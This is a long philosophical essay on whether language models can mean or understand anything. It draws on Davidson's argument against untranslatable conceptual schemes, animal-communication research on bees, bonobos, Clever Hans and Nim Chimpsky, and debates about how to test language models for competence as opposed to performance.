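Extending a classification of knowledge from organisms to machines risks assuming that the higher kinds of knowledge require the lower ones. Among animals, the kinds seem to form a hierarchy. Creatures that can explain an eclipse can also find food and avoid what hurts them, because evolution produced the simpler abilities first and kept them. A language model can write out a proof but has never needed to avoid anything, so it doesn't fit anywhere in this hierarchy. If each kind of knowledge is defined by what the knower can do, a model can have one kind and lack another that every worm has. The hierarchy describes the order in which evolution built animals, and it would take a separate argument to show that a system built in another order cannot know.

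| Theory | Condition | Animal | Language model | Basis of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grice | Nested intentions to be understood | Most signals fail | Disputed; depends on what an intention is | Argument, but only about telling someone something |
| Enactive view | Acting to meet one's own needs | Passes | Fails | Partly argument (causes), largely precedent (needs) |
| Searle | Causal powers like those of a brain | Apes and dogs pass | Fails if all it does is run a program | Argument that programs are insufficient; precedent for the rest |
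| Bender and Koller | Access to more than the form of language | Passes for what it has met; the octopus fails for the islands | Fails if trained on text alone; unsettled otherwise | Argument about data |
| Causal theories | A chain of use leading back to the thing | Even a parrot may pass | Passes if no intention is needed | Argument, but about reference and not understanding |
| Teleosemantics | A history that selected states for a function | The frog passes | Possibly passes after posttraining | Argument; the restriction to biology is precedent |
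| Yildirim and Paul | Abilities, for instrumental knowledge | Passes for its own tasks | Passes; worldly knowledge only by degrees | Definition by ability |

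## Whether there could be thought that humans could not recognise

Several of the theories above would allow a Martian to mean and know things, but they leave open how different its thoughts could be from ours. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nothing could think or speak in a way that people were wholly unable to interpret. If he was right, a thinking machine would have to share many of our beliefs and concepts, whatever it was made of. He reached this conclusion by asking what interpretation involves, not by surveying known creatures, so his argument avoids the usual weakness of the argument from precedent.

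### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that different peoples or periods might organise experience through entirely different systems of concepts. He treated a conceptual scheme as a language or a set of mutually translatable languages, so two schemes differ if translation between them fails. The failure is total if no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other, and partial if only some sentences can be.

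His case against total failure runs roughly as follows:

1. To count a creature's noises as speech, we must be able to credit it with particular beliefs and intentions.
2. We cannot credit it with such specific beliefs unless we can interpret what it says.
3. We cannot begin to interpret what it says unless we assume that most of its beliefs are true, as far as we can judge.
4. So any creature that we can recognise as a speaker shares many of our beliefs, and we can translate a good deal of what it says.

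Davidson illustrates the first two steps with a man who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright. The man must intentionally represent himself as believing this. It is hard to see how we could justify crediting a creature with a belief about perseverance and honour if we couldn't translate any of its sentences.

The third step is the principle of charity. Suppose that you and a friend are watching a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat look alike except for the position of the small mast at the back. If his eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch than that he mistook one boat for the other. You work out what he means by assuming that he can see what is in front of him. With a complete stranger, you would have to make such assumptions about almost everything. You can observe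 only which sentences the stranger accepts as true, and that depends both on what the sentences mean and on what the stranger believes, so you have to hold one fixed to find out the other.

These steps concern what people could recognise. They do not yet show that nothing exists beyond that, and Davidson knew it. Simply declaring that uninterpretable activity is not speech would be a decree, he thought, and the claim needed an argument. So he asked what it could mean to call something a language if we could never translate it. One answer is that its sentences organise the world or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and to describe what the alien language arranges we would have to pick out things in ways familiar to us. Another answer is that its sentences fit all the possible evidence. Davidson replied that this only means they are true. An alien scheme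 would therefore be one that is largely true but untranslatable, and he claimed that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. He relied here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences *s*, a statement of this form:

*s* is true if and only if *p*

Here *p* is a translation of *s* into our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, we have nothing to put in place of *p*.

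This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Tarski's requirement tests whether a theory of truth for a given language is adequate, and it does not follow that there is nothing more to our idea of truth than translation. Before 1952 nobody could read Linear B, the script on certain Bronze Age tablets from Greece and Crete, but scholars could sensibly suppose that some of the tablets recorded truths. Davidson could answer that the scholars expected somebody to translate the tablets eventually, since people had written them. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the supposition would make sense without that expectation.

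Davidson also considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If one of them told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him. But this doubt becomes less reasonable the better we communicate with Saturnians about everything else. After years of reliable conversation with them, their word would be some evidence that the Plutonians speak.

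### Belief without language

Davidson held that a person cannot lose language and still be able to think. In two later essays, "Thought and Talk" and "Rational Animals", he went further and argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. He reasoned that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken. This requires a contrast between what someone holds true and what is true, which he thought arises only among creatures that interpret one another's speech.

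Davidson discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a nearby maple. People naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether it also believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, or in the tree it climbed last time. We could ask a person, but nothing the dog does seems to settle the question. This shows that we can't say exactly what the dog believes, but not that it believes nothing. A dog that gives up on the oak and tries the maple has corrected a mistake, and it is not obvious that the dog needed the idea of a mistake to do so.

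Davidson's condition reverses the usual argument from precedent. Dogs perceive the world and have purposes, but he denies them beliefs because they do not speak. Language models produce sentences, but that doesn't mean they meet his condition. We interpret speakers by attributing beliefs and desires that fit what they do, and Cappelen and Dever (2024) point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI system may have neither beliefs nor desires.

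A shared vocabulary is also not enough to establish shared concepts. Davidson imagined a government minister who wants people to stop talking about emotions and to name bodily states instead. A citizen who obeys may use the new words with the old meanings, and the minister cannot tell from the vocabulary alone whether this has happened. Similarly, a model that uses the word "grief" might or might not have our concept of grief, and we would need to see it use the word in a wide range of ways to help us decide.

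### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson was committed to a kind of idealism, on which whatever exists must be something that people like us could conceive. In the reconstruction given by Edward (2009) in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel asks us to consider people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. The rest of us can grasp truths that they could never be taught to understand. Similarly, there might be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above theirs, and who might grasp truths that we never could.

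If a philosopher among the nine-year-olds argued that every truth must be one his people could grasp, he would plainly be wrong. We know this because we grasp some of the truths he is missing, but as far as anyone knows, nobody can see what we are missing in the same way. So the case shows that we cannot rule out thoughts beyond human reach, though it does not show that there are any. Perhaps we should expect them, since it would be an odd coincidence if human minds had stopped developing exactly when they could grasp everything.

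Edward thinks that Nagel has not refuted Davidson, because Nagel only explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us and does not answer Davidson's reasons for rejecting that belief. He compares this to answering a determinist by explaining why belief in free will is natural. The criticism is fair, but Davidson's reasons depend heavily on his claim about truth and translation. If that claim is doubtful, there is less reason to reject the natural view.

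Edward gives a different example, in which a child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign because the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and will never be able to follow explanations this complicated. Yet the child has the necessary concepts, such as king, move and checkmate. A truth can therefore be expressible in someone's concepts and still be beyond their understanding. So even if Davidson was right that our language can express every truth, there might be some truths we could never understand, which is why Edward rejects the charge that Davidson was an idealist.

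In both examples, someone recognises a thinker without being able to follow everything it thinks. The child knows that the players are thinking. The nine-year-olds could talk to us about dinner and the weather and reasonably conclude that we have thoughts, even though they could not understand calculus. These examples support the possibility of thoughts that humans could not understand, but they are not evidence for total failure, because they involve thinkers that humans could recognise.

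### The lion that could talk

Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He did not explain why, and his readers disagree about the reason. Anyone persuaded by Davidson will think the remark undermines itself, because if nobody could understand the lion, nobody would have a reason to say it was talking.

The surrounding text suggests a milder reading. Just before mentioning the lion, Wittgenstein describes how we might enter a country with strange traditions, master its language, and still not "find our feet" with the people. On this reading, we might translate the lion's sentences correctly and still not understand why it said them. That would not conflict with Davidson, since the translation would have succeeded.

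*Expertise revisited I* (2016) gives a sociological reading of Wittgenstein's talking lion, arguing that we would not understand it because most of its friends have lions' bodies and interests. A cub with the potential for conversation could in principle grow up among people and talk about chairs as we do, even though its legs are different from ours. This argument relies on the principle that an individual can fully understand a way of life through immersion in its language alone, without taking part in its practices. If this principle also applied to machines, it would support the view that language models can understand human ways of life, since they have been exposed to a great deal of language but have not taken part in the practices. But a person immersed in a language normally talks with other people for years, and pretraining on text is not obviously equivalent.

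Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws the opposite conclusion from Wittgenstein's remark about the lion. He reads it as a point about shared practices, the activities in which people use words and correct each other's use of them. An observer might match the lion's sentences to its actions, but Fenoglio calls this projection rather than real comprehension. He thinks the point applies "with even greater force" to language models, because a model has no commitments, no stake in the conversation and no accountability for what it says. People decide whether its answers are correct and bear the consequences of acting on them. On his account, a model's answers can be useful in human practices, but only humans take part in those practices.

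Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a model has joined in a community's practices, because joining in depends on standing, not ability. Others must be able to challenge a participant, hold it to what it said and penalise it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing. But if standing depends on how a community treats a system, we cannot tell from its absence whether the system is thinking. The comparison with the lion is also inexact. A pride of talking lions would have its own practices, so a lion could mean something that we failed to understand, whereas Fenoglio objects that the model takes part in no such practices.

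### Counting what a description can reach

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call the internal states that represent such distinctions xeno-representations. These would be stranger than a new idea such as the mermaid once was, which anybody who knows about people and fish can understand. As a hypothetical example, they describe a state that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact that no human concept captures.

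They write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains is the set of xeno-representations:

X = M \ H

To show how much room there might be for such things, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible properties with the number of possible descriptions. At any one point in its processing, a network's internal state is a list of numbers. A property is any way of dividing the possible states into those that have it and those that lack it. The argument then has four steps:

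1. Every description in words, formulas or code is a finite string of symbols.
2. One can put all finite strings in a list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. The properties that they describe therefore also form a list.
3. If the numbers in a state can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, and no list can contain every property of infinitely many states.
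4. So some properties have no description.

The third step follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor. If somebody claims to have listed every property as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, we can pair each property with a different state, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. We can then define a property Q that s₁ has exactly when it lacks P₁, s₂ has exactly when it lacks P₂, and so on. Q differs from P₁ at s₁, from P₂ at s₂, and so on, so it cannot be on the list.

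The proof is sound, but it applies equally well to a cup of tea. The tea's temperature varies continuously, so it has more properties than anyone could describe, but that is no reason to think that tea has alien concepts. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states with nothing in common. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count an internal structure as a representation only if it systematically tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation. They say that whether any trained model has representations outside human concepts is an empirical question.

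The proof gives even less support to xeno-representations than this suggests. Engineers store a trained network as a finite file of weights, together with a finite program that runs it. Any distinction the network computes therefore has a finite description, such as "the states from which this network, with these weights, goes on to produce that result". No such network can compute a property that has no description. If xeno-representations exist, they must have descriptions that people cannot understand, which is much the same trouble that Edward's child has at the chessboard.

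Real networks also store their numbers with finite precision. A network with *N* possible states has 2ᴺ possible properties, and one could in principle describe any of them by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues argue that the gap is then a matter of description length. A single number stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, and most of its 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ properties need a description of about 65,536 bits, or roughly 8,000 characters. For two such numbers, most descriptions would need about 500 million characters, or roughly a thousand novels. A large model has thousands of these numbers at each step. But its weights and program take up far less space than a typical description of one of its properties would, so the distinctions it computes are among the rare ones with comparatively short descriptions. Those descriptions may still run to many gigabytes, far more than anyone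 can take in. Counting properties does not establish whether shorter and more intelligible descriptions exist.

### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish designating a representation from interpreting it, which is more useful than the counting argument. Designating a representation means identifying it, for instance by giving its coordinates or a procedure that finds it, while interpreting it means saying in human concepts what distinction it makes. Researchers could repeatedly find a pattern of activity, measure when it occurs, and strengthen or remove it to see how the model's output changes, all without knowing what the pattern means. Only experiments can establish whether a given model contains a pattern that resists interpretation.

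An observer who had never heard of ultraviolet light could still show that bees reliably choose one of two flowers that look identical to her. She would have good evidence that the bees were telling the flowers apart before she could say what difference they were detecting.

This seems to threaten Davidson's claim that any evidence that an activity is uninterpretable is also evidence that it is not speech. But a Davidsonian can point out that a heart valve also has a location and predictable effects, and it doesn't mean anything. A representation is supposed to differ from a valve in that it tracks a regularity. To show that a pattern does this, however, researchers need some way to specify the regularity, and once they can do that, they have begun to interpret the pattern. If they have only a list of inputs that activate the pattern, and don't know what those inputs share, they have strong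 evidence that the pattern does something but weaker evidence that it represents something.

Davidson was also writing about beliefs and speech, which belong to a whole speaker. Some cells in the human visual system respond to edges at a particular angle, but nobody thinks such a cell believes anything about edges. A xeno-representation might likewise help produce a thought without being one. So the distinction shows how people could study an internal state they cannot interpret, but not that the state belongs to a mind they have failed to recognise.

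### Partial failure is enough

If a model had a concept that no human could grasp, translation would fail only in part, because people can interpret much of what the model produces. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap with human concepts, since models learn mostly from human writing. Davidson accepted that such local failures are intelligible. One language may have a predicate that matches nothing in another, and the speakers can see where the gap is because they agree about so much else. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI system that searches medical, weather and crime records to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It identifies a cause that fits no human category such as disease or violence. Without sharing the system's concept, we could see which cases it grouped together and check whether its predictions came true.

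Davidson denied that such gaps ever amount to a different conceptual scheme. He argued that when somebody seems to think differently from us, no principle forces us to say that the difference lies in their concepts rather than their beliefs, as with the friend who said "yawl". That may be right, but someone who wants to know whether a machine has thoughts that we lack can accept it, because the machine has something we lack whether we call the difference one of concepts or of beliefs.

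It is harder to make sense of discovering a thinker that we could not interpret at all. If a spacecraft arrived and we could not translate a word its crew said, we would still conclude that somebody had planned the journey. That conclusion already involves a little interpretation, because it credits the crew with a purpose and some true beliefs about orbits. Without even that much, it is hard to see what would distinguish an unrecognisable thinker from a complicated process such as the weather. Davidson seems right on this point, even if his claim about truth is wrong. We may be unable to prove that no such thinkers exist, but we would have no reason to identify any particular thing as one.

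Language models answer questions in languages we speak, so any thinking of theirs that we could not recognise would have to occur alongside much that we can interpret. Davidson's argument does not rule out this combination.

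## Behavioural studies of animals and language models

Davidson denied beliefs to every creature without language, so on his view, whether other animals have beliefs depends on how far their signals differ from language. Biologists and linguists have argued about that difference for decades, mostly from behavioural evidence. They have overestimated animals in some cases and underestimated them in others, and people who test language models have since made several of the same mistakes.

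### The search for what only humans do

For most of the twentieth century, scholars looked for a property that human language has and animal communication lacks. According to Cartmill's *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* (2023), a linguist would propose a property, animal researchers would look for it in the species they studied, and eventually someone would find a simpler form of it. The researchers often had to broaden the definition first, and linguists then objected.

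Cultural transmission occurs in birds as well as people. Just as people learn their language from others, many birds learn their songs from adults. Some learn them only during a critical period in infancy, and different populations have different dialects.

The next proposed mark of language was reference, the use of a signal to denote something in the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) gives the textbook example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call tend to run up trees. The eagle call makes more of them look at the sky and run into bushes, and the snake call makes them stand on two legs and look down. Later work suggests that only the males' calls divide neatly into three types. Researchers called this "functional reference" because nobody knew whether the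 callers intended to refer to anything. The proposed mark of language then became displaced reference, which is reference to absent things, until experiments showed that apes can point at something present to indicate something absent.

The evidence for grammar in animals is weaker. Birdsong follows rules about which sounds may come next, and most birds notice when a recording breaks them, but there is little evidence that the order changes what a song means. Some linguists think human language differs in using recursion, which is applying a rule to its own output, as in "the friend of the friend of the friend". One study found that starlings could tell recursive patterns of sound from others, but critics replied that the birds might have been counting.

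Cartmill does not conclude that animals have language. No species has any of these properties to the degree that humans do, and probably none has the whole set. But she noticed that the claim of human uniqueness then shifted from the structure of language to the minds of its users. On the newer view, humans communicate by making it obvious that they are communicating and by working out what others mean by what they do. For example, you might slide your glass towards someone pouring wine to show that you want some. Or Susan asks at a party whether George is there, Lila answers that she saw an orange truck when she came, and Susan infers that George has arrived. This view is close to Grice's account of meaning. It holds that human communication requires a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want, while animals merely exchange fixed codes.

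Cartmill objects that researchers have looked for codes in animals and for something richer in people. To show that a call has a meaning, they usually play a recording of it to other animals and look for an immediate, predictable reaction. By that standard, she points out, her own article would mean nothing unless it reliably made readers react in a particular way. Researchers also tend to discard signals that have no regular effect. One team recorded 102 gestures in gorillas and analysed the function of only the ten most common. Cartmill's own study of orangutans described 64 gestures and analysed the meaning of 40. This selection excludes rare and playful gestures, in which an ape would be most likely to improvise.

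She suggests that researchers give animals the same benefit of the doubt they give toddlers, whose ambiguous movements count as communication if they accompany known signals. This would identify more communication, but it would also lead to more mistakes, because we know that toddlers will go on to talk and have no comparable knowledge about orangutans.

Strict experiments also correct human guesses. People used to think that chickens had one alarm call for eagles and another for foxes. But when researchers showed chickens videos of foxes on a screen overhead, the chickens gave the "eagle" call, and eagles on the ground prompted the "fox" call. The calls indicate where the attack is coming from. Human observers had sorted them by species because that is how people sort predators.

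### The dance of the honeybee

Honeybees provide one of the best cases of displaced reference. In the 1940s the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out how a bee's movements, when she returns from a good patch of flowers, indicate where it is. On the vertical comb inside the dark hive, she runs in a straight line while waggling her abdomen, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. If she runs straight up, the food lies towards the sun, and if she runs 40 degrees to the right of vertical, it lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun. She waggles for roughly one second per kilometre of distance to the food.

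Zoologists can read the honeybee's waggle dance, but that does not prove that bees can. Von Frisch trained foragers to visit a feeder and then set out scented plates fanned out in different directions. Most newcomers arrived at plates near the direction the dance indicated. In the 1960s Adrian Wenner and others objected that the newcomers might simply be following smells that the dancers had brought home.

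In the 1970s James Gould made bees misread a dance to test whether they follow its directions. If a bright lamp shines in the hive, bees treat it as the sun and measure the angle of the dance from the lamp instead of from the vertical. Gould painted over the three small eyes on top of the foragers' heads, which made them less sensitive to light. The foragers ignored the lamp and danced by gravity, but the unpainted bees watching them read the dance by the lamp. Most of the recruits went where the misread dance pointed, not where the foragers had fed. In 2005 another team fitted recruits with tiny transponders and tracked them by radar. Bees that had watched a dance for a feeder 200 metres away flew about that far in the right direction. When the team released bees from a different starting point, the bees flew the same course from there and missed the feeder.

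These experiments leave little doubt that bees pass on information about a place none of them can currently see. They don't show that the dancing bee intends anything, or that her audience thinks about her. So an animal can have displaced reference without the mind-reading that theorists later considered the basis of language.

The dance is also very limited. Von Frisch put a hive at the foot of a radio mast and a feeder at the top. The foragers danced vigorously when they came down, but the recruits searched the surrounding fields, because the dance cannot indicate "up". If understanding a signal means being able to use it correctly in new cases, bees have only a limited understanding of their own signals.

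Biologists often define a signal as something that evolved because of its effect on others, and that works because the others evolved a response to it. The bee's dance fits this definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that human words and sentences do not, because people learn them. Nobody concludes from this that humans fail to communicate. When a definition based on one group of communicators excludes another that plainly communicates, people change the definition.

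### How wild bonobos combine calls

Human language is compositional, in that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Berthet (2025), in *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, distinguishes two kinds. In trivial compositionality, the meanings of the parts add up, so a "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer. In non-trivial compositionality, one part modifies the other, so a "bad dancer" is bad at dancing but may be an excellent person. Many researchers believed that animals lacked the non-trivial kind.

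Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) reported compositionality in the calls of wild bonobos in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*. For each of 735 calls by 30 animals, observers noted which of 336 features of the situation were present, such as what the caller was doing and how its audience then behaved. Of these calls, 170 were combinations, meaning two calls within two seconds of each other. The team then used a statistical technique to place every call in an abstract space, where calls from similar situations lie close together, and treated the average position of each type of call as its meaning. They considered a combination a candidate for compositionality if its position differed from what its parts would suggest.

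They identified four compositional combinations. In one, a high hoot ("pay attention to me") joins a low hoot ("I am excited"), and together they seem to mean something like "pay attention to me, I am in distress". In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, Townsend concluded that the common ancestors of humans and bonobos were already using compositionality extensively at least seven million years ago. But in Smithsonian Magazine's *There might be something human in the way bonobos communicate*, he says the team would never claim that bonobos have language.

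In *Structure without semantics* (August 2026), Wartel, Lind and colleagues challenged the statistics. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets in which a virtual coin toss decided every feature of every situation, so no call meant anything. The original analysis should have found a significant result in about 5% of these, but it found at least one in 34.5%, and in 84.3% when the artificial data had gaps in the same places as the real data. They then randomly shuffled the names of the calls in the real data, rebuilt the whole space each time, and measured how well it separated the types. About 26% of the shuffled versions separated them at least as well as the true names did.

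This seriously weakens the bonobo result, but it does not show that bonobos lack compositionality. The simulations counted any dataset with at least one significant comparison, whereas the bonobo team reported four combinations, so neither percentage is the chance of getting the team's result by luck. The shuffling test compares all call types at once, including single calls. Taken at face value, its result gives no reason to think that bonobos use even single calls such as the peep and the whistle in different situations. Perhaps they don't, but the test may also be too weak to detect real differences when each combination occurs only 5 to 18 times in the dataset.

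Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, had already raised the possibility that bonobos memorise each of their four combinations as a unit, just as English speakers learn "blackboard" as a single word and apply it to green boards. Better statistics would not rule this out. Each combination relates to its parts in its own way, and one of them looks trivial, so no general rule covers all four.

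The best evidence against memorisation is success with something new. A person who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" understands "bad mopper" at once. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues tried a similar test on Japanese great tits, which have one call that means "alert" and another that summons companions. When they hear the two in sequence, they mob a predator. The researchers replaced the second call with the willow tit's summoning call, and the great tits reacted much as before. If the great tits had learnt that call by living near willow tits, this is good evidence that they follow a rule for combining calls. But their reaction may be inborn, because European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of American chickadees, birds they have never met. Klinedinst suggests repeating the experiment with Japanese tits that have never lived alongside willow tits. If those birds ignore the mixed call,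 the case for a rule is stronger.

Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* reports that the bonobo team consider observation far more efficient than playing recordings to animals. They are surely right, and observation let them survey a whole repertoire. But observing when animals make a call leaves it uncertain what the hearers got from it. Gould could settle that question for bees because he controlled what the dancers and their audience could see.

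### Clever Hans and Nim Chimpsky

Observers have also greatly overestimated animals' abilities. Around 1900, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Hans answered correctly for strangers when von Osten was absent, and a committee of experts found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans failed when nobody he could see knew the answer. Pfungst discovered that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans was remarkably good at reading posture, and he stopped when he saw them straighten. They did this unknowingly, and Pfungst found the movement hard to suppress even after he knew about it.

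In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee among people in New York, hoping to show that an ape could make sentences. He named the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that only humans have grammar. Nim learnt about 125 signs from American Sign Language. Terrace's team recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs and found some order in the shorter ones. For example, "more" tended to come first.

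Terrace changed his mind when he studied the videotapes and paid attention to the teachers. Much of what Nim signed repeated what a teacher had just signed. His combinations did not grow steadily longer, as a child's sentences do, and the longest, sixteen signs, mostly repeated a request for an orange. In 1979 Terrace and his colleagues reported that they had no good evidence that Nim produced sentences.

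Other ape researchers blamed the project for Nim's poor results. He had some sixty teachers in a few years, and many of his lessons were drills in a small bare room. Later work found that he signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation. The lessons may well have hidden some of his ability, which is a reason to distrust the low estimate of it. But this does not restore the evidence for sentences, because the prompting on the tapes still explains most of the impressive combinations of signs.

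### Morgan's Canon and the exaggerated human

In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised psychologists never to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain what it did, a rule now known as Morgan's Canon. Morgan had watched his terrier Tony learn by accident to open the garden gate. Tony used to push his head between the railings in various places, and one day he happened to lift the latch. It took weeks of such accidents before he went straight to the right spot. A passer-by who saw him open the gate after that might have thought that he understood latches.

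Morgan's canon assumes that mental faculties form a scale from low to high, so it is hard to apply where nobody knows the scale. For a person, memorising ten thousand sums is much harder than learning to add. For a neural network with billions of weights, memorising them might be easier, so "it memorised the answers" may be the simpler explanation for a network but the less simple one for a child. The canon also guards only against crediting an animal or model with too much, so an observer who always prefers the lower explanation will sometimes credit it with too little.

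The philosopher Cameron Buckner criticized how these comparisons treat humans. He coined "anthropofabulation" for defining mental abilities in human terms and then exaggerating how well humans exercise them. In the earlier example of the orange truck, a theorist may credit Susan with a chain of reasoning about Lila's intentions when she may simply associate the truck with George. An ape that made the same kind of association would get no credit, on the ground that association is not real inference. Buckner's point means that experimenters should test humans under the same conditions as apes, instead of comparing an actual ape with an ideal person, but it doesn't show that apes reason about intentions.

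### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish what a subject does on a test from what it can do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student's performance can exceed their competence if they cheat, or fall short of it if they panic.

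Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who test language models routinely ask whether a model succeeded because it saw the answers in training, but seldom ask whether it failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. They call taking failure at face value auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks factors outside the ability in question that can spoil performance. An animal, for example, may fail to touch a mark on its face in front of a mirror because it does not recognise itself, or because it does not mind the mark.

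The equivalent for a model can be the wording of the question. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models could tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". This can be done by asking a model which sentence is better English, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. Someone who used only the first might have concluded that a model lacked the grammar, when it had trouble making explicit judgements about grammar.

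A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as many times as the experimenter allows before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. With the same training and the same question, the model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Similarly, many models can solve some problems only when they write out intermediate steps.

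This reasoning can excuse any failure. If we blame every failure on bad conditions, no failure counts as evidence of inability. Someone could even say that Clever Hans was competent at arithmetic under ideal conditions, which included a questioner who knew the answer. That condition doesn't count, because the questioner gave Hans the answer. An experimenter who removes an obstacle has to show that the help did not itself produce the success, and this was the central question in two disputes about language models.

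### Nested grammar

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested eight language models on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the outer subject "keys" requires "are", and the inner subject "man" requires "holds". The models were nearly perfect on the inner verb, and better than people had been in earlier experiments. The researchers then added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The models' accuracy on the inner verb fell below the 50% expected from guessing between "hold" and "holds". People coped better than the models with these longer sentences, and the researchers concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle.

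In 2023 Andrew Lampinen pointed out that people tested on nested sentences had received instructions, practice and feedback beforehand, while language models had been tested without any preparation. When he put a few example sentences into the prompt of a model with 70 billion weights, it did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people might not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at first, but seem to have improved during the experiment.

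His examples more likely indicated what sort of text to expect than taught the model the grammar on the spot. A handful of sentences is very little to learn nested agreement from, and the improvement did not depend much on which words and structures he used in them. The people had also had more preparation than the model, so anyone who disqualifies the model because of the examples must disqualify the people too. For about a year, this difference in preparation was mistaken for a difference between minds. The models in this dispute are several generations old, and their scores are no guide to current ones.

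### Letter-string analogies

The dispute over analogies is less settled. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or exceeded the average of a group of university students on this and several other kinds of puzzle.

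Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model relied on its frequent exposure to the ordinary alphabet. In 2024 they gave people and models the same puzzles in alphabets with some or most of the letters out of order. For example, if an alphabet begins x, c, t, a, k, b and "x c t" changes to "x c k", then "c t a" should change to "c t b". People's scores remained high, but those of GPT-3 and its successors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

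Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of that period did badly. When Webb's team let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it could handle the new alphabets. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. People have to count too, but they find it easy and can look back at the printed alphabet.

Whether the program or GPT-4 solved the problem depends on what counts as solving it. A program can find the letter two places after "a", but to write a useful program, GPT-4 had to notice that moving two places was the relevant change. This supports Webb and colleagues on whether GPT-4 can see the analogy. Lewis and Mitchell still have a point about generality, because a person who sees the analogy can apply it to an unfamiliar alphabet unaided, and those models mostly could not.

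### Different ways of succeeding

The critics in both disputes started from a failure, but mechanistic chauvinism, which Millière and Rathkopf also criticise, leads people to dismiss a success because the method differs from ours. Suppose a network learns a general procedure for addition that no human uses. It can add numbers it has never encountered, so the strangeness of its procedure is no reason to deny that it can add. A giant table of memorised sums would be different, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. Millière and Rathkopf hold that competence depends on how general and flexible the method is, not on whether it resembles the human one.

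They consider an objection much like the argument from precedent. Humans are the only undisputed case of thinking in language, and models learn from human text, so perhaps human cognition is the only proper standard. They agree that research has to begin with humans, because we need some idea of what to look for. But following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat a human ability as a search template, not as a list of conditions that anything with the ability must meet. A biologist who knows only birds may reasonably begin a search for flying animals by looking for feathers, but she should not rule out bats because they have none.

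They also want to use evidence to decide whether a model has some competence, which would be impossible if the definition of that competence required neurons. They therefore recommend comparing the procedures that systems carry out, regardless of what the systems are made of.

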